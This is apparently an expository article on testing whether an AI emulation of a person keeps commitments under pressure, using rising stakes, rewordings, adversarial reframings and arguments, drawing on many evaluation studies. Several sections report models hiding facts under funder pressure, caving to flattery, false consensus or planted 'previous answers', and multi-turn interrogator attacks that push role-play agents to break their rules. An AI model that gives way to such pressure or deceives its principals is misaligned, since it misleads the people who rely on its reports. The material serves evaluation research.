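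A perfectly flat curve meets the pass mark because it never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average curves were notably flat. With reasoning on, it had a reliable trend in only 58% of cases, the lowest figure of all. Some of its apparent coherence may therefore come from choices that did not change along the ladder.

A flat line from the scientist's emulation could likewise mean that its honesty is firm or that it has ignored the money. To tell which, the tester can test the same sums against something she would readily give up, such as her place at a conference dinner. If the emulation skips the dinner for $1,000 but still reports the failed experiment when $1 million is at stake, it has taken the money into account.

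The tester should also express the same loss in different units. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and multiplied every penalty by the same factor, which they varied from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory this shouldn't affect play, because it only changes the game's units, but the cooperation rate of xAI's Grok 4.20 ranged from 27% to 91%. The scale also changed the effect of instructions about character. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more when told they were cooperative than when told they were selfish, but when no penalty exceeded 1, they cooperated more when told they were selfish.

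Stating a cost or reward in numbers can also produce a different response from describing it in words. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which uses a later version of the pain game, reports that a small Google model often gave up points for a pleasure rated from 1 to 10, but mostly kept maximising points when the prompt described the pleasure in words. If the scientist's emulation abandons its commitment at "$100,000" but not at "$0.1 million" or "a year of a postdoc's salary and equipment", the tester has measured its response to how the amount is written.

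### Subtracting the underlying model's response

Suppose the emulation's rate of honest reports falls by 30 points between the control and the $100,000 letter. The underlying model might have fallen by 30 points too, or by 60. To separate what the information about the person contributed, let h be the rate at which a system keeps the commitment, and define

effect of pressure = (h_emulation, pressure − h_emulation, control) − (h_underlying, pressure − h_underlying, control).

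A negative value means pressure moved the emulation further from the commitment than it moved the underlying model. Zero means it moved both equally. If the emulation's rate goes from 96% to 91% and the underlying model's goes from 95% to 60%, the effect is +30 points. The tester can calculate the effect at every step of the ladder, but estimating it takes more data than estimating a single rate because it combines the errors of four rates. With 100 runs in each condition, the margin of error in this example is about 13 points.

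One benchmark has the figures for this calculation on a real person. It measured honest disclosure by a model fine-tuned on the emails of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, and by the model before that fine-tuning:

| | Control | Under pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | 89.4% | 34.8% | −54.6 points |
| Model fine-tuned on Epstein's emails | 44.7% | 19.6% | −25.1 points |

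Pressure lowered the fine-tuned model's honesty by 25.1 points and the comparison model's by 54.6, so the difference is −25.1 − (−54.6), or +29.5 points. The fine-tuned model was less honest in both conditions, and most of the difference the emails made was there before any pressure. Someone who saw only the pressured results, 19.6% against 34.8%, might wrongly conclude that the emails had taught the model to give way.

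The figures also don't show that the fine-tuned model resists pressure better. It started at 44.7%, so it could not have fallen by 54.6 points as the underlying model did. Pressure removed similar shares of the two models' honest disclosures, 61% for the underlying model and 56% for the fine-tuned one. But the gap is wide again when measured in odds. The odds of honesty fell about 16-fold in the underlying model and about threefold in the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model lost no more than the underlying one on any of these scales, but whether it lost much less depends on the scale. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing situations in which both models start at similar rates.

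The larger question is why honesty halved in the control. The benchmark can't show that Epstein's character was the cause, because it had no model fine-tuned on another person's emails. Business email is often short and leaves things out, so training on anyone's might make a model less forthcoming. Fine-tuning on any text may also weaken the honesty that the developer trained in. Fine-tuning a second model on the emails of a scrupulous businessman of the same period would help to rule out these two explanations. Even then, a gap between the two models could come from what the underlying model already knew about Epstein, just as prose in Trump's style may bring out Trump's own views.

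The benchmark also had no record of how Epstein would have answered, and he died in 2019, so nobody can ask him. We therefore can't tell whether the model, at 44.7%, was more honest than he was, less honest or about the same. The benchmark shows that the fine-tuning changed the model's honesty, but not that the change came from him.

### What models say they value and what they choose

Studies of ordinary assistant models suggest that asking the emulation at what point it would abandon a commitment would be of little use, though it would be much easier than running every step of a ladder.

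Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own rates of behaviour such as caving to pushback, lying under pressure and misusing tools. They then correlated the predictions with what the models did across different conditions. The correlation averaged 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. The models evidently had some idea of how AI assistants behave, but almost no idea of how they differed from other assistants. They also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

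Other measures also show a gap between what models say about themselves and how they behave. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a correlation of −0.14 between how guarded models said they were and how guarded human raters found them, even though the raters' judgements of this trait were the most reliable in the study. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), higher self-ratings on several traits went with lower scores in scenarios. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) comes closest to testing trade-offs. Models stated how many times worse a missed diagnosis was than a false alarm, and these ratios were often exaggerated compared with the ones their decisions implied.

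People's choices also depart from the values they profess, so an emulation whose choices do the same is not necessarily unfaithful. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people a standard values questionnaire and a set of everyday dilemmas. The values they professed correlated with the values behind their choices at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. In the dilemmas, correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, while every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or more. So an emulation that falls back on its underlying model's choices will choose much as any other model would, whatever values it professes in the person's voice.

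Models can act on a value when the prompt names it and they give up nothing by acting on it. Huang and colleagues told four models to pick the option that best fitted a given value, and the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time. Telling them to answer as someone who held that value lowered accuracy by at most 6.6 percentage points for any model and value.

Statements also predict actions better when the question is narrow. In experiments with 11 frontier models, answers about whether a model intended to do a specific thing predicted its behaviour about as well as such answers do in people, provided that the question and the behaviour came in the same conversation, but answers to broad personality questions did not. When the two came in separate conversations, the models' answers still predicted habits instilled by training, such as implicit bias, but not behaviour strongly prompted by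 the immediate context, such as flattery. Giving the models a persona made their statements more consistent from one conversation to the next but did not make their behaviour match those statements.

For the scientist's emulation, "Would you leave out a failed experiment if a $100,000 renewal depended on it?" is therefore a better question than "How much do you value honesty?" But if the tester asks it just before sending the letter, the emulation may report the failure only to stay consistent with its answer. Asking in a separate conversation avoids this, but the link between statements and actions seems weakest in contexts like pressure from a funder.

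Some of the gap may come from forcing a choice on a model that has no settled preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer "equal" or "depends" to moral dilemmas, and counted those answers separately instead of ranking them. Such answers would also be worth recording in a test that makes a commitment harder to keep at each step, because the emulation may start to answer "it depends" well before it abandons the commitment.

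### What is at stake for a model

The scientist would feel the loss of $100,000, since she might have to let a postdoc go. The model earns no salary and would be no poorer if the funder withdrew, so raising the dollar amount in steps may not make the commitment any harder for it to keep.

In most of these tests, the model loses something only within a story. The raise in the dilemmas of Yuan and colleagues is a number in a prompt, and the model's choice leads only to more text. Fictional losses take few resources to test and are easy to grade, and they do change what models choose. But a model might treat them as plot details and choose whatever makes the better story.

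A model responds more strongly when keeping a commitment interferes with its assigned task, because developers train models to complete tasks. In the pain game, the prompt told the model to maximise its points, so avoiding pain meant doing worse at its task. Testers could likewise give the scientist's emulation the task of getting the grant renewed, which an honest report would put at risk. But this would measure obedience as well as honesty. An emulation that leaves out the failed experiment might be following its instructions, whereas the scientist would be protecting her income.

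A test can also use the work itself as the stake. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier studies for calling a preference "revealed" when the model had only answered a hypothetical question. In its experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then carried out the one they chose. When the choice was between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, the models usually favoured the shorter one more if the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative. The models also strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. Telling an unwelcome truth may therefore be a stake for a model even when no money is involved, and an emulation could bring that reluctance to the funder's letter even if the scientist rather enjoys giving bad news.

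Keeping a commitment can also leave others worse off. Mikaelson and colleagues told models that their tokens would determine how many extra processor cores an AI system received, how strongly developers would steer its later behaviour, or how much money a person got. All nine models except GPT-5.6 changed their choices in response to at least one of these consequences, nearly always towards the sure amount. Mikaelson and colleagues take no position on whether any model believed the consequences were real.

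Five of the nine models chose differently depending on who received the tokens, even when the tokens bought nothing. In place of a gamble worth ten tokens on average, Claude Opus 5 would settle for about one token less when choosing for a person than when choosing for itself, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 for nearly two less. A tester therefore has to consider whose loss the prompt describes. The grant belongs to the scientist, so "you are Dr. Lee" makes its loss the emulation's own, while "you are writing on behalf of Dr. Lee" makes it someone else's. The two wordings could produce different curves, and the relevant curve is the one for the wording the emulation will work under.

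A good reply to this worry is that a faithful emulation should act as the person would when the stakes are real, whether or not anything is at stake for the emulation. A biographer can judge what her subject would have done with a bribe without being offered one herself. On this view, the model needs to represent how much the scientist wants the grant but doesn't need to want it too, and the test is whether its choices match the ones she makes when the money is real.

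The reply sets a demanding standard, because people behave differently with imagined money than with real money. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) notes that raising the hypothetical payoffs in a lottery leaves people's aversion to risk unchanged, while raising real payoffs increases it. An emulation that had learned how the scientist talks about large sums might reproduce her answers to hypothetical questions and still misjudge what she would do with real money. Interviews helped only a little in Park and colleagues' money games, which gives some reason to expect this.

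Assistant models, at least, treat imaginary money differently from the way people do. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average value of a hypothetical gamble from $10 to $10 million, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash became more cautious. At $10, they accepted a sure sum about 5% below the gamble's average value, and at $10 million they accepted one about 15% below. In this respect they resembled people playing for real money. They may have learned the pattern from human writing, or their training may have made them cautious about anything important. Only a pattern learned from human writing would help an emulation, which would still have to learn where the scientist departs from it.

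To check whether it has, the tester needs some of her real choices where the sum at stake is known. She can't risk $1 million for an experiment, but she may once have turned down a consulting fee that came with conditions, or told a funder about an accounting error in her favour. The tester can withhold those records from the archive, recreate each situation with the actual sum at stake, and see whether the emulation chooses as she did. For the lowest steps, she could make new choices with small sums of her own money. Above the largest sum she has ever turned down, the tester has none of her choices to compare with the emulation's curve.

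## Rewording a situation and arguing against a commitment

Besides changing the sum of money in the funder's letter, a tester can keep the sum fixed and reword the request, change a fact in it, or have the funder argue for it.

### Rewordings and changes of fact

Suppose the letter asks the scientist to leave the failed third experiment out of her report and mentions that the board "has not seen" it. The tester writes two more versions. In one, the board "has yet to see" the experiment, which means the same thing. In the other, the board "has now seen" it. Changing "not" to "now" alters only one character, but it removes most of what was wrong with the request, because leaving the experiment out would no longer hide it from the board.

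A rewording changes the language and keeps the moral facts, so the choice should stay the same. A change of fact keeps nearly all the language and alters something that matters morally, so the choice should move if the source person's would. Suppose the scientist would leave the experiment out once the board had seen it. Three emulations might respond like this:

| Emulation | "Has not seen" | "Has yet to see" | "Has now seen" |
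|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the facts | Reports it | Reports it | Leaves it out |
| Never moves | Reports it | Reports it | Reports it |
| Follows the wording | Reports it | Leaves it out | Reports it |

A tester needs both rewordings and changes of fact. An emulation that never changes its answer would pass every rewording test, though it may only be insisting on reporting whenever a letter mentions a failed experiment. Changes of fact alone wouldn't distinguish that emulation from one whose answers depend on the wording.

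In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played an agent at a financial service, with instructions to send customers a link to the privacy policy instead of explaining it. A customer wanted a direct answer, and the model gave one almost every time, however the experimenters phrased the scenario and however sensitive the data was. They then changed the facts so that everyone involved agreed on disclosure in half the runs and on the link in the other half. The model chose the agreed option in about 72% of runs, when always disclosing would have scored 50%. In some transcripts it insisted on explaining the policy even after the legal team had warned of errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked for the link.

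An emulation might also react to any edit, so the tester needs a version that changes a morally irrelevant fact, such as the day the board meets. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) includes similar controls. Its moral pairs contrast, for example, lying to save innocent lives with lying to save one's public face, while its control pairs are plain descriptions, such as a sentence about summer weather in Paris. Matching the size of the edits is harder. The two versions had the same number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) in only 64% of the moral pairs, and in only 15% of the pairs in another set about etiquette, prudence and other non-moral norms.

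### When people's judgements moved and models' did not

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond to what a sentence means or to its resemblance to familiar text. They took 30 descriptions of behaviour from earlier psychological studies and wrote a second version of each with a changed fact. For example, a man who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the altered set on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times. One of them, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

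| Raters | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, altered items | Average shift between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

On the original items, any of these models would have looked like an excellent stand-in for the participants. People rated working on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.60 on average, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 3.86. When the item was reworded so that the prisoners were rightfully convicted, the human average fell to −1.35, but GPT-4o-mini still rated it 3.81.

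Some of the altered items are strange. In one, a person closes an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and in another, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten. A model might treat such sentences as mistakes and rate what the writer probably meant, although the instructions told both people and models that the odd wording was not an error. But the item about prisoners is ordinary, and GPT-4o-mini failed on it completely.

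The averages are also a poor guide to any one person's response. Each participant saw only one version of each item, and responses varied most on the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners (a standard deviation of 2.93 points). Someone who opposes imprisonment might approve of both campaigns, and an emulation of her whose response didn't change between them would be right. As with the pressured letter and its control, the change in the emulation's choices has to be compared with the change in the source person's own choices.

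### Newer models do move

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on current models. The nearest later test is *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026), which added context to 302 moral dilemmas and gave them to 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one dilemma, the only way to save some hostages is to kill a gang leader. The added context might state the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace the hostages with "your family". Nearly all the models became more willing to break the moral rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, so we can no longer safely assume that models hardly react to such changes.

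But the models responded to different changes than people did. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the family version moved judgements most (12.2 points) and the version about consequences least (8.3). The models, on average, responded most to consequences and least to family. Agreement on the unedited dilemmas was also a poor guide to agreement about the changes. GPT-4o-mini matched people's judgements on 65% of the unedited dilemmas and OpenHermes 2.5 on only 35%. Yet when the edit was a vivid description of suffering, OpenHermes's shifts correlated better with people's (0.61 against 0.50). With only 20 dilemmas, these correlations are imprecise, but an emulation that agrees with the scientist about the original letter could easily disagree with her about the edited one.

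These edits also show that it can be hard to tell which facts matter morally. A strict utilitarian would call "your family" a rewording, since the number of lives is the same, but most people would call it a change of fact. The vivid descriptions did not change the outcomes, yet they shifted people's answers by 10.5 points. The source person has to say which differences matter to her, ideally before testing begins. She should also answer the reworded versions, because wording may sway her too.

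### How far a rewording can move a model

A tester has to know how often the emulation changes its answer when nothing has changed. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had a language model edit 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all preserved the original conflict. Four other models then judged who was at fault.

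Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This is within the range of ordinary noise, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of the posts even when the text was identical. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%, well above the noise. The format of the question mattered even more. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, or moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt, could change whom the models blamed, and pairs of structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time. An emulation might therefore answer a letter addressed to the scientist differently from a question about a scientist who receives such a letter. The tester should use whichever form the emulation will encounter in its work.

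A tester needs more than one rewording of each situation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tested nine models on five paraphrases of each scenario, all with the same facts and figures, and each model answered each paraphrase 100 times. For eight of the nine models, the rate of choosing a given action differed by more than 50 percentage points between two paraphrases of the same scenario, and the largest difference was 99 points. If the scientist's emulation reports the failed experiment in 95% of runs with one letter, the tester doesn't yet know how it would respond if a different secretary had worded the same request.

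### Building a misleading reframing

Neutral rewordings measure stability. An adversary chooses the wording that makes a breach look acceptable. Five common techniques, applied to the funder's request, might read like this:

| Technique | What the funder writes |
|---|---|
| Euphemism | "Please streamline the results section to two experiments." |
| Urgency | "The file closes in ten minutes, so send the two-experiment version." |
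| Authority | "Our scientific director expects the two-experiment version." |
| False consensus | "All our other grant holders send only what worked." |
| Breach as loyalty | "Anyone loyal to her team would send the two-experiment version." |

Each version should leave the moral facts unchanged. If the funder writes that the director has read about the failed experiment and approved leaving it out, somebody responsible now knows the truth, and the scientist might reasonably feel differently. If the funder writes that two of her staff will lose their jobs, the letter adds a harm to other people. Readers can check for such changes as they would for the crossed archives, this time listing who knows about the failed experiment and who stands to lose.

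Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) automate the rewriting in *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*. They instruct an auxiliary model to add one of five stressors (time pressure, emotional distress, moral uncertainty, deception or conflict of interest) to an ordinary prompt while preserving the task. A program then rejects any rewrite that lacks words associated with the stressor, such as "urgent" or "immediately". The researchers also read a small sample. Each test prompt combines two stressors, and the order matters because the second rewrite builds on the first. After the tested model replies, the procedure adds another stressor to the conversation and repeats.

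The check for stressor words doesn't show that the rewording kept the moral facts the same. In the method's worked example, a request for advice on settling a workplace dispute fairly is reworded so that the decision is due in five minutes, one party is the user's close friend, and the user's manager expects support for that friend. The friendship and the manager's expectation are new facts that might lead a thoughtful person to answer differently.

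Jamshidi and colleagues ran the procedure on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. All three became less robust as stressors accumulated, DeepSeek fastest and Llama slowest. Responses that started with low robustness scores tended to collapse, while those with high scores held. The results tables contain symbols in place of numbers, so the size of these effects is unclear. The scoring would also need replacing before use on an emulation. It rewards stock phrases of refusal, and it measures drift as the distance between successive sets of scores, which grows as much when a model becomes more careful as when it becomes less careful. For the scientist's emulation, the tester can instead score whether the report includes the third experiment.

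Some details of phrasing deserve their own tests, such as whether a claimed consensus is unanimous. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) measured how social influence shifted eight models' answers to 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. In one experiment, a model discussed a dilemma with three copies of itself that took assigned positions. The five more capable models held their view when two of the three copies opposed it, and some became more confident than when all three agreed with them. When all three opposed it, these models gave up their view in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the two weaker models. A false consensus of "most grant holders" may therefore test very little, while "all our grant holders" could be effective.

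Arguments for a position within two steps of the model's own closed 30% to 50% of the gap, while arguments for a position at least four steps away closed only 7% to 24%. The funder might therefore have more success with two smaller requests, first asking the emulation to move the failed experiment to an appendix and later asking it to drop the appendix, than with a single request to omit the experiment.

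When a prompt described a position the model had not favoured as "your previous answer", three of the older models adopted it in 80% to 100% of trials, compared with 29% to 47% when the prompt attributed the same position to "some people". The five newer models adopted the supposed previous answer in only 12% to 42% of trials. This technique is especially relevant to an emulation because a funder can write, "As you told us last year, null results can wait." The scientist would know whether she had said that, but her emulation would have to check the archive and might accept the claim without doing so.

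### Several strategies in one conversation

A determined funder would try several techniques. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which one model plays a role, a second model, the interrogator, tries to make it break the role's rules, and a program scores the transcript. The roles were a healthcare assistant who must not diagnose, a customer support agent who must not reveal personal data, and a financial adviser who must not guarantee returns. The interrogator used six strategies: pulling the agent out of its role, probing its ethical limits, inducing contradictions, confusing it, challenging its authority and manipulating it emotionally. Each conversation lasted ten turns, and the interrogator was more likely to use the easier strategies in the first three. In the baseline, it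 only tried to pull the agent out of its role.

| Role | Overall score, one strategy | Overall score, mixed strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support agent | 0.867 | 0.693 |
| Financial adviser | 0.850 | 0.661 |
| Healthcare assistant | 0.837 | 0.634 |

Mixed strategies lowered the scores by 0.17 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ethical violations were rare in the first three turns and much more common after the sixth, so a test of one or two messages would have missed most of them. Challenges to authority and emotional manipulation were the most damaging strategies for Llama 3.3 70B, the main model, and for the two other models that played the healthcare assistant.

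The comparison shows that a tester who tries several strategies finds more failures. It doesn't show that combining strategies adds anything, because emotional manipulation alone might have lowered the scores as much. To find out, a tester would run each strategy alone for ten turns, then the combination, and a friendly conversation of the same length, since long conversations can change a model's behaviour without any pressure. The scoring also relies heavily on keywords. It counts "to be honest" as a sign that the agent has abandoned its role, which would unfairly lower the score of an emulation of a scientist who often says it.

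### Commitments lost and commitments never present

Suppose two emulations both report the failed experiment in 40% of runs after ten turns of argument, but before the argument one reported it in 95% of runs and the other in 45%. The first lost its commitment under pressure, while the second had hardly any to begin with, so its builder would waste time making it more resistant to argument. The model fine-tuned on Epstein's emails was mostly like the second, since it disclosed honestly less than half the time even without pressure.

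*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) measured initial failure and later drift separately in a simulated society. The study gave about 1,200 agents the demographic details and values of real participants in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Two dimensions summarised the values, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Each agent had about six conversations with people of other cultures on subjects such as unions and the retirement age, and kept a summary of every conversation in memory. A judging model rated the values that each agent expressed in its first two conversations, then in its whole history.

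| Model | Expressed its assigned values at the start | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

These figures use the stricter of two scoring rules. More than half the agents never showed the values their prompts described, and few changed afterwards. But the drift figures count all the agents, including those that never showed their assigned values and so could not lose them. If every agent that drifted had started out faithful, the loss among faithful agents would be about 4% for GPT-4o, 9% for Gemini and 20% for Gemma. The method also understates drift somewhat, because the whole history includes the first two conversations.

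The initial failures seem to come partly from stereotypes. When Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details from 82 agents and left only their values, the share that expressed those values at the start rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. Telling an agent to be persuasive multiplied its odds of failing by three to five. A builder who adds the scientist's age, nationality and religion to a prompt, or asks the emulation to argue her case forcefully, could therefore weaken the values the prompt is meant to convey.

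The two results are compatible, even though the role-playing agents failed late and the simulated citizens failed early. A rule such as "never diagnose" is explicit and close to what developers already train models to do, so an agent can follow it from the first turn and break it only when someone deliberately pushes it to. A profile of traditional values may conflict with the model's default values from the start. The citizens also faced ordinary disagreement, not tactics chosen to wear them down.

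The matched control for the scientist's emulation is the same request without any argument. The tester should report how often a commitment that held in the control also holds after the argument, and separately count commitments that rarely appeared in the control.

### Caving in and changing one's mind

An emulation that gives up a commitment it clearly had hasn't necessarily failed. For example, if the funder were running a clinical trial and wrote, "Your result suggests our dose is poisoning patients, and a repeat will take a year," the scientist might well decide that her rule about unrepeated results wasn't meant for this case. If she would, an emulation that kept to the rule would be less like her than one that made an exception.

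The tester can pair this argument with a bad one of the same length, tone and confidence: "Your result suggests our product will sell well, and a repeat will take a year." Suppose that, across a set of such requests, the scientist and three emulations abandon the rule this often:

| | After a good argument | After a bad argument |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist | 60% | 10% |
| Emulation open to reasons | 65% | 10% |
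| Emulation that caves in | 65% | 60% |
| Emulation that never moves | 5% | 5% |

The test needs both good and bad arguments. If all the arguments were bad, an emulation that never changes its position would score best, and if all were good, one that gives in to every argument would look as faithful as one that is open to reasons. The same problem arises with rewordings and changes of fact, since a good argument draws attention to a fact that matters and a bad one only adds pressure.

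The pairs have to differ in the quality of the reasons and in little else. Wang and Koch had a similar problem, because their arguments for distant positions might have been worse arguments. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness and clarity without telling it how far each was from the model's own position. Adjusting for these ratings, length and sentiment changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3% to 19%. A tester of emulations should have people rate the arguments, since the same arguments may convince both a judging model and the underlying model. The scientist can rate them herself in a separate session and say which reasons ought to persuade someone in her position.

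Her reactions are harder to collect than the emulation's because she can't forget an argument she has read, while the emulation can start each conversation afresh. The tester can write a dozen similar requests, attach a good argument to half at random and a bad one to the rest, and have her answer each one before and after reading the argument. The tester then gives the emulation the same requests with the same arguments.

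It would also help to ask her again a month later, without repeating the argument. If she has returned to her old answer, she probably only gave in at the time, and if she keeps the new one, the argument probably persuaded her. The same inference is riskier for an emulation, because it can stick to a new answer without ever having had a good reason to adopt it. In Wang and Koch's experiments, after a model had adopted a planted position that it hadn't originally favoured, it read an argument for its original view. Seven of the eight models still preferred the planted position in 26% to 47% of those trials, and the eighth did so in 86%, although the prompts that planted the positions had given no reasons for them.

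The scientist may give in to flattery from funders more often than her emulation does. She might give in half the time, and know it, while the emulation gives in on one run in ten. The emulation would then be an inaccurate copy of her conduct in this respect, though she might prefer its answers to her own.

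## Setting a person's commitments against each other

The scientist's own commitments can conflict even without outside pressure from money or argument. Suppose a student's carelessness ruined the third experiment, and the funder asks who was responsible. A full answer would hurt the student, who is applying for jobs, and a vague one would mislead the funder. Most people would say they value honesty, loyalty and kindness, but they differ in which one they give up when they can't keep all three.

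Conflicts between values are therefore good evidence about individuals. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* adopts Schwartz's theory, in which no value is good or bad in itself and people differ only in how they rank values. Almost any model would endorse honesty, so an emulation's endorsement of it has a likelihood ratio near 1. The ratio is much higher if the emulation protects the student where the scientist would and the underlying model would not.

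### From a list of commitments to a set of conflicts

The list can start with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which *Personalized Alignment* used with 959 Americans. It has 57 short descriptions of people, and the respondent rates from 1 to 6 how similar each one is to her. The scorer averages the ratings for each of 19 values, then adjusts for the respondent's overall average, since some people rate everything highly. A positive score means she rated the value above her own average.

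No general questionnaire covers unrepeated results. The tester can add narrower commitments by asking the scientist what she has refused to do and which decisions she found hard, and by looking for such decisions in her records. Three commitments give three pairs and ten give 45, but not every pair is worth testing, because some values rarely conflict. For this reason, *Personalized Alignment* took its 132 pairs from different regions of Schwartz's scheme.

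Each situation has to make it impossible to keep both commitments. Suppose a student's mistake ruined an experiment, and the scientist in charge wants both to be honest with the funder and to protect the student. If the funder asks only what went wrong, the scientist can truthfully blame a contaminated sample without mentioning the student. The funder should therefore ask who was responsible. Some people will still avoid choosing, for example by offering to discuss it by phone, and the tester should count those replies separately instead of assigning them to either commitment.

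Testers could adapt scenarios from several recent benchmarks. For *Personalized Alignment*, a language model wrote 1,501 first-person dilemmas, about a dozen for each pair of values, and three model judges checked that each contained a real conflict with two defensible sides. The study also found such conflicts in 25% of the requests for personal advice in a sample of 10,000 opening messages to chatbots. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) has over 410,000 scenarios, including variants worded to favour one value, which could help show how much slant it takes to change a choice. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), the model faces the conflict while carrying out a task of up to 50 steps, so the benchmark records what the model does instead of what it advises. A tester would have to rewrite any of these scenarios around the scientist's work and ask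 her which of her commitments they involve.

### A ranking from paired choices

*Agent-ValueBench* turns such choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each commitment v has a strength θ_v, and the probability that a prevails over b is

P(a over b) = σ(θ_a − θ_b),

where σ is the same function as in the cost curve. Only differences between strengths matter, so the tester can set their sum to zero.

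Suppose the scientist, her emulation and the underlying model each face 20 different situations for each pair of commitments:

| Choice | Scientist | Emulation | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over loyalty | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Honesty over kindness | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Loyalty over kindness | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

When every pair comes up equally often, ranking the commitments by strength gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. For the scientist, honesty wins 33 times, loyalty 16 and kindness 11. The best-fitting strengths are 1.04 for honesty, −0.32 for loyalty and −0.72 for kindness. With these strengths, honesty would beat loyalty 80% of the time and kindness 85%, and loyalty would beat kindness 60%, which matches the table.

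All three rankings put honesty first, so a tester who checked only the top commitment would call the emulation faithful. But the emulation ranks kindness above loyalty, like the underlying model and unlike the scientist. The scientist's preference between those two is uncertain, because she chose loyalty over kindness only 12 times out of 20, and someone with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The difference between her and the emulation is a little more certain, at 35 percentage points with a margin of error of about 29.

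### Cycles and context

A single scale of strengths can't represent every pattern of choices. Suppose the scientist puts honesty over loyalty, loyalty over kindness and kindness over honesty, each in 14 of 20 situations. Every commitment then has 20 wins, so the model gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair, although she actually split 14 to 6 on each. The tester therefore has to compare the fitted probabilities with the actual choices before trusting the ranking.

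Weak cycles are often noise. Someone who chose at random would produce a cycle about a quarter of the time, leaving ties aside. A cycle in which the winner of each pair is chosen at least 14 times out of 20 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. A cycle that strong most likely arises because the same commitment takes different forms in different pairs. For example, she may put kindness to the dying above honesty, but loyalty above politeness to strangers. Splitting kindness into two commitments would then remove the cycle. If the cycle persists in new situations, it is part of how she chooses, and a faithful emulation should reproduce it.

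A person's choice between two commitments can also depend on context. The scientist's 16 choices of honesty over loyalty might be ten out of ten when a funder is asking and six out of ten when a rival laboratory is. An emulation that chose honesty eight times in ten with both would have the same overall rate but be wrong about each. Fitting separate strengths for each context solves this but requires more situations.

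*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) placed 43 models on the same scales as American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters. Many of the models looked moderate overall only because strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others. The paper also attributes these positions to a model in a given role, such as voter or justice, and not to the model in general. An emulation may likewise rank a person's commitments differently when answering a questionnaire than when writing to a funder.

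### Votes in the European Parliament

Legislators are useful people to emulate because they make many recorded choices under competing loyalties. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) tried to predict 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 proposals in 2024. Most members belong both to a national party and to a European group of like-minded parties. The prompt gave a language model the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, party and group. It then presented the group representatives' speeches on the proposal, in random order and without names, and asked the model to vote for, vote against or abstain.

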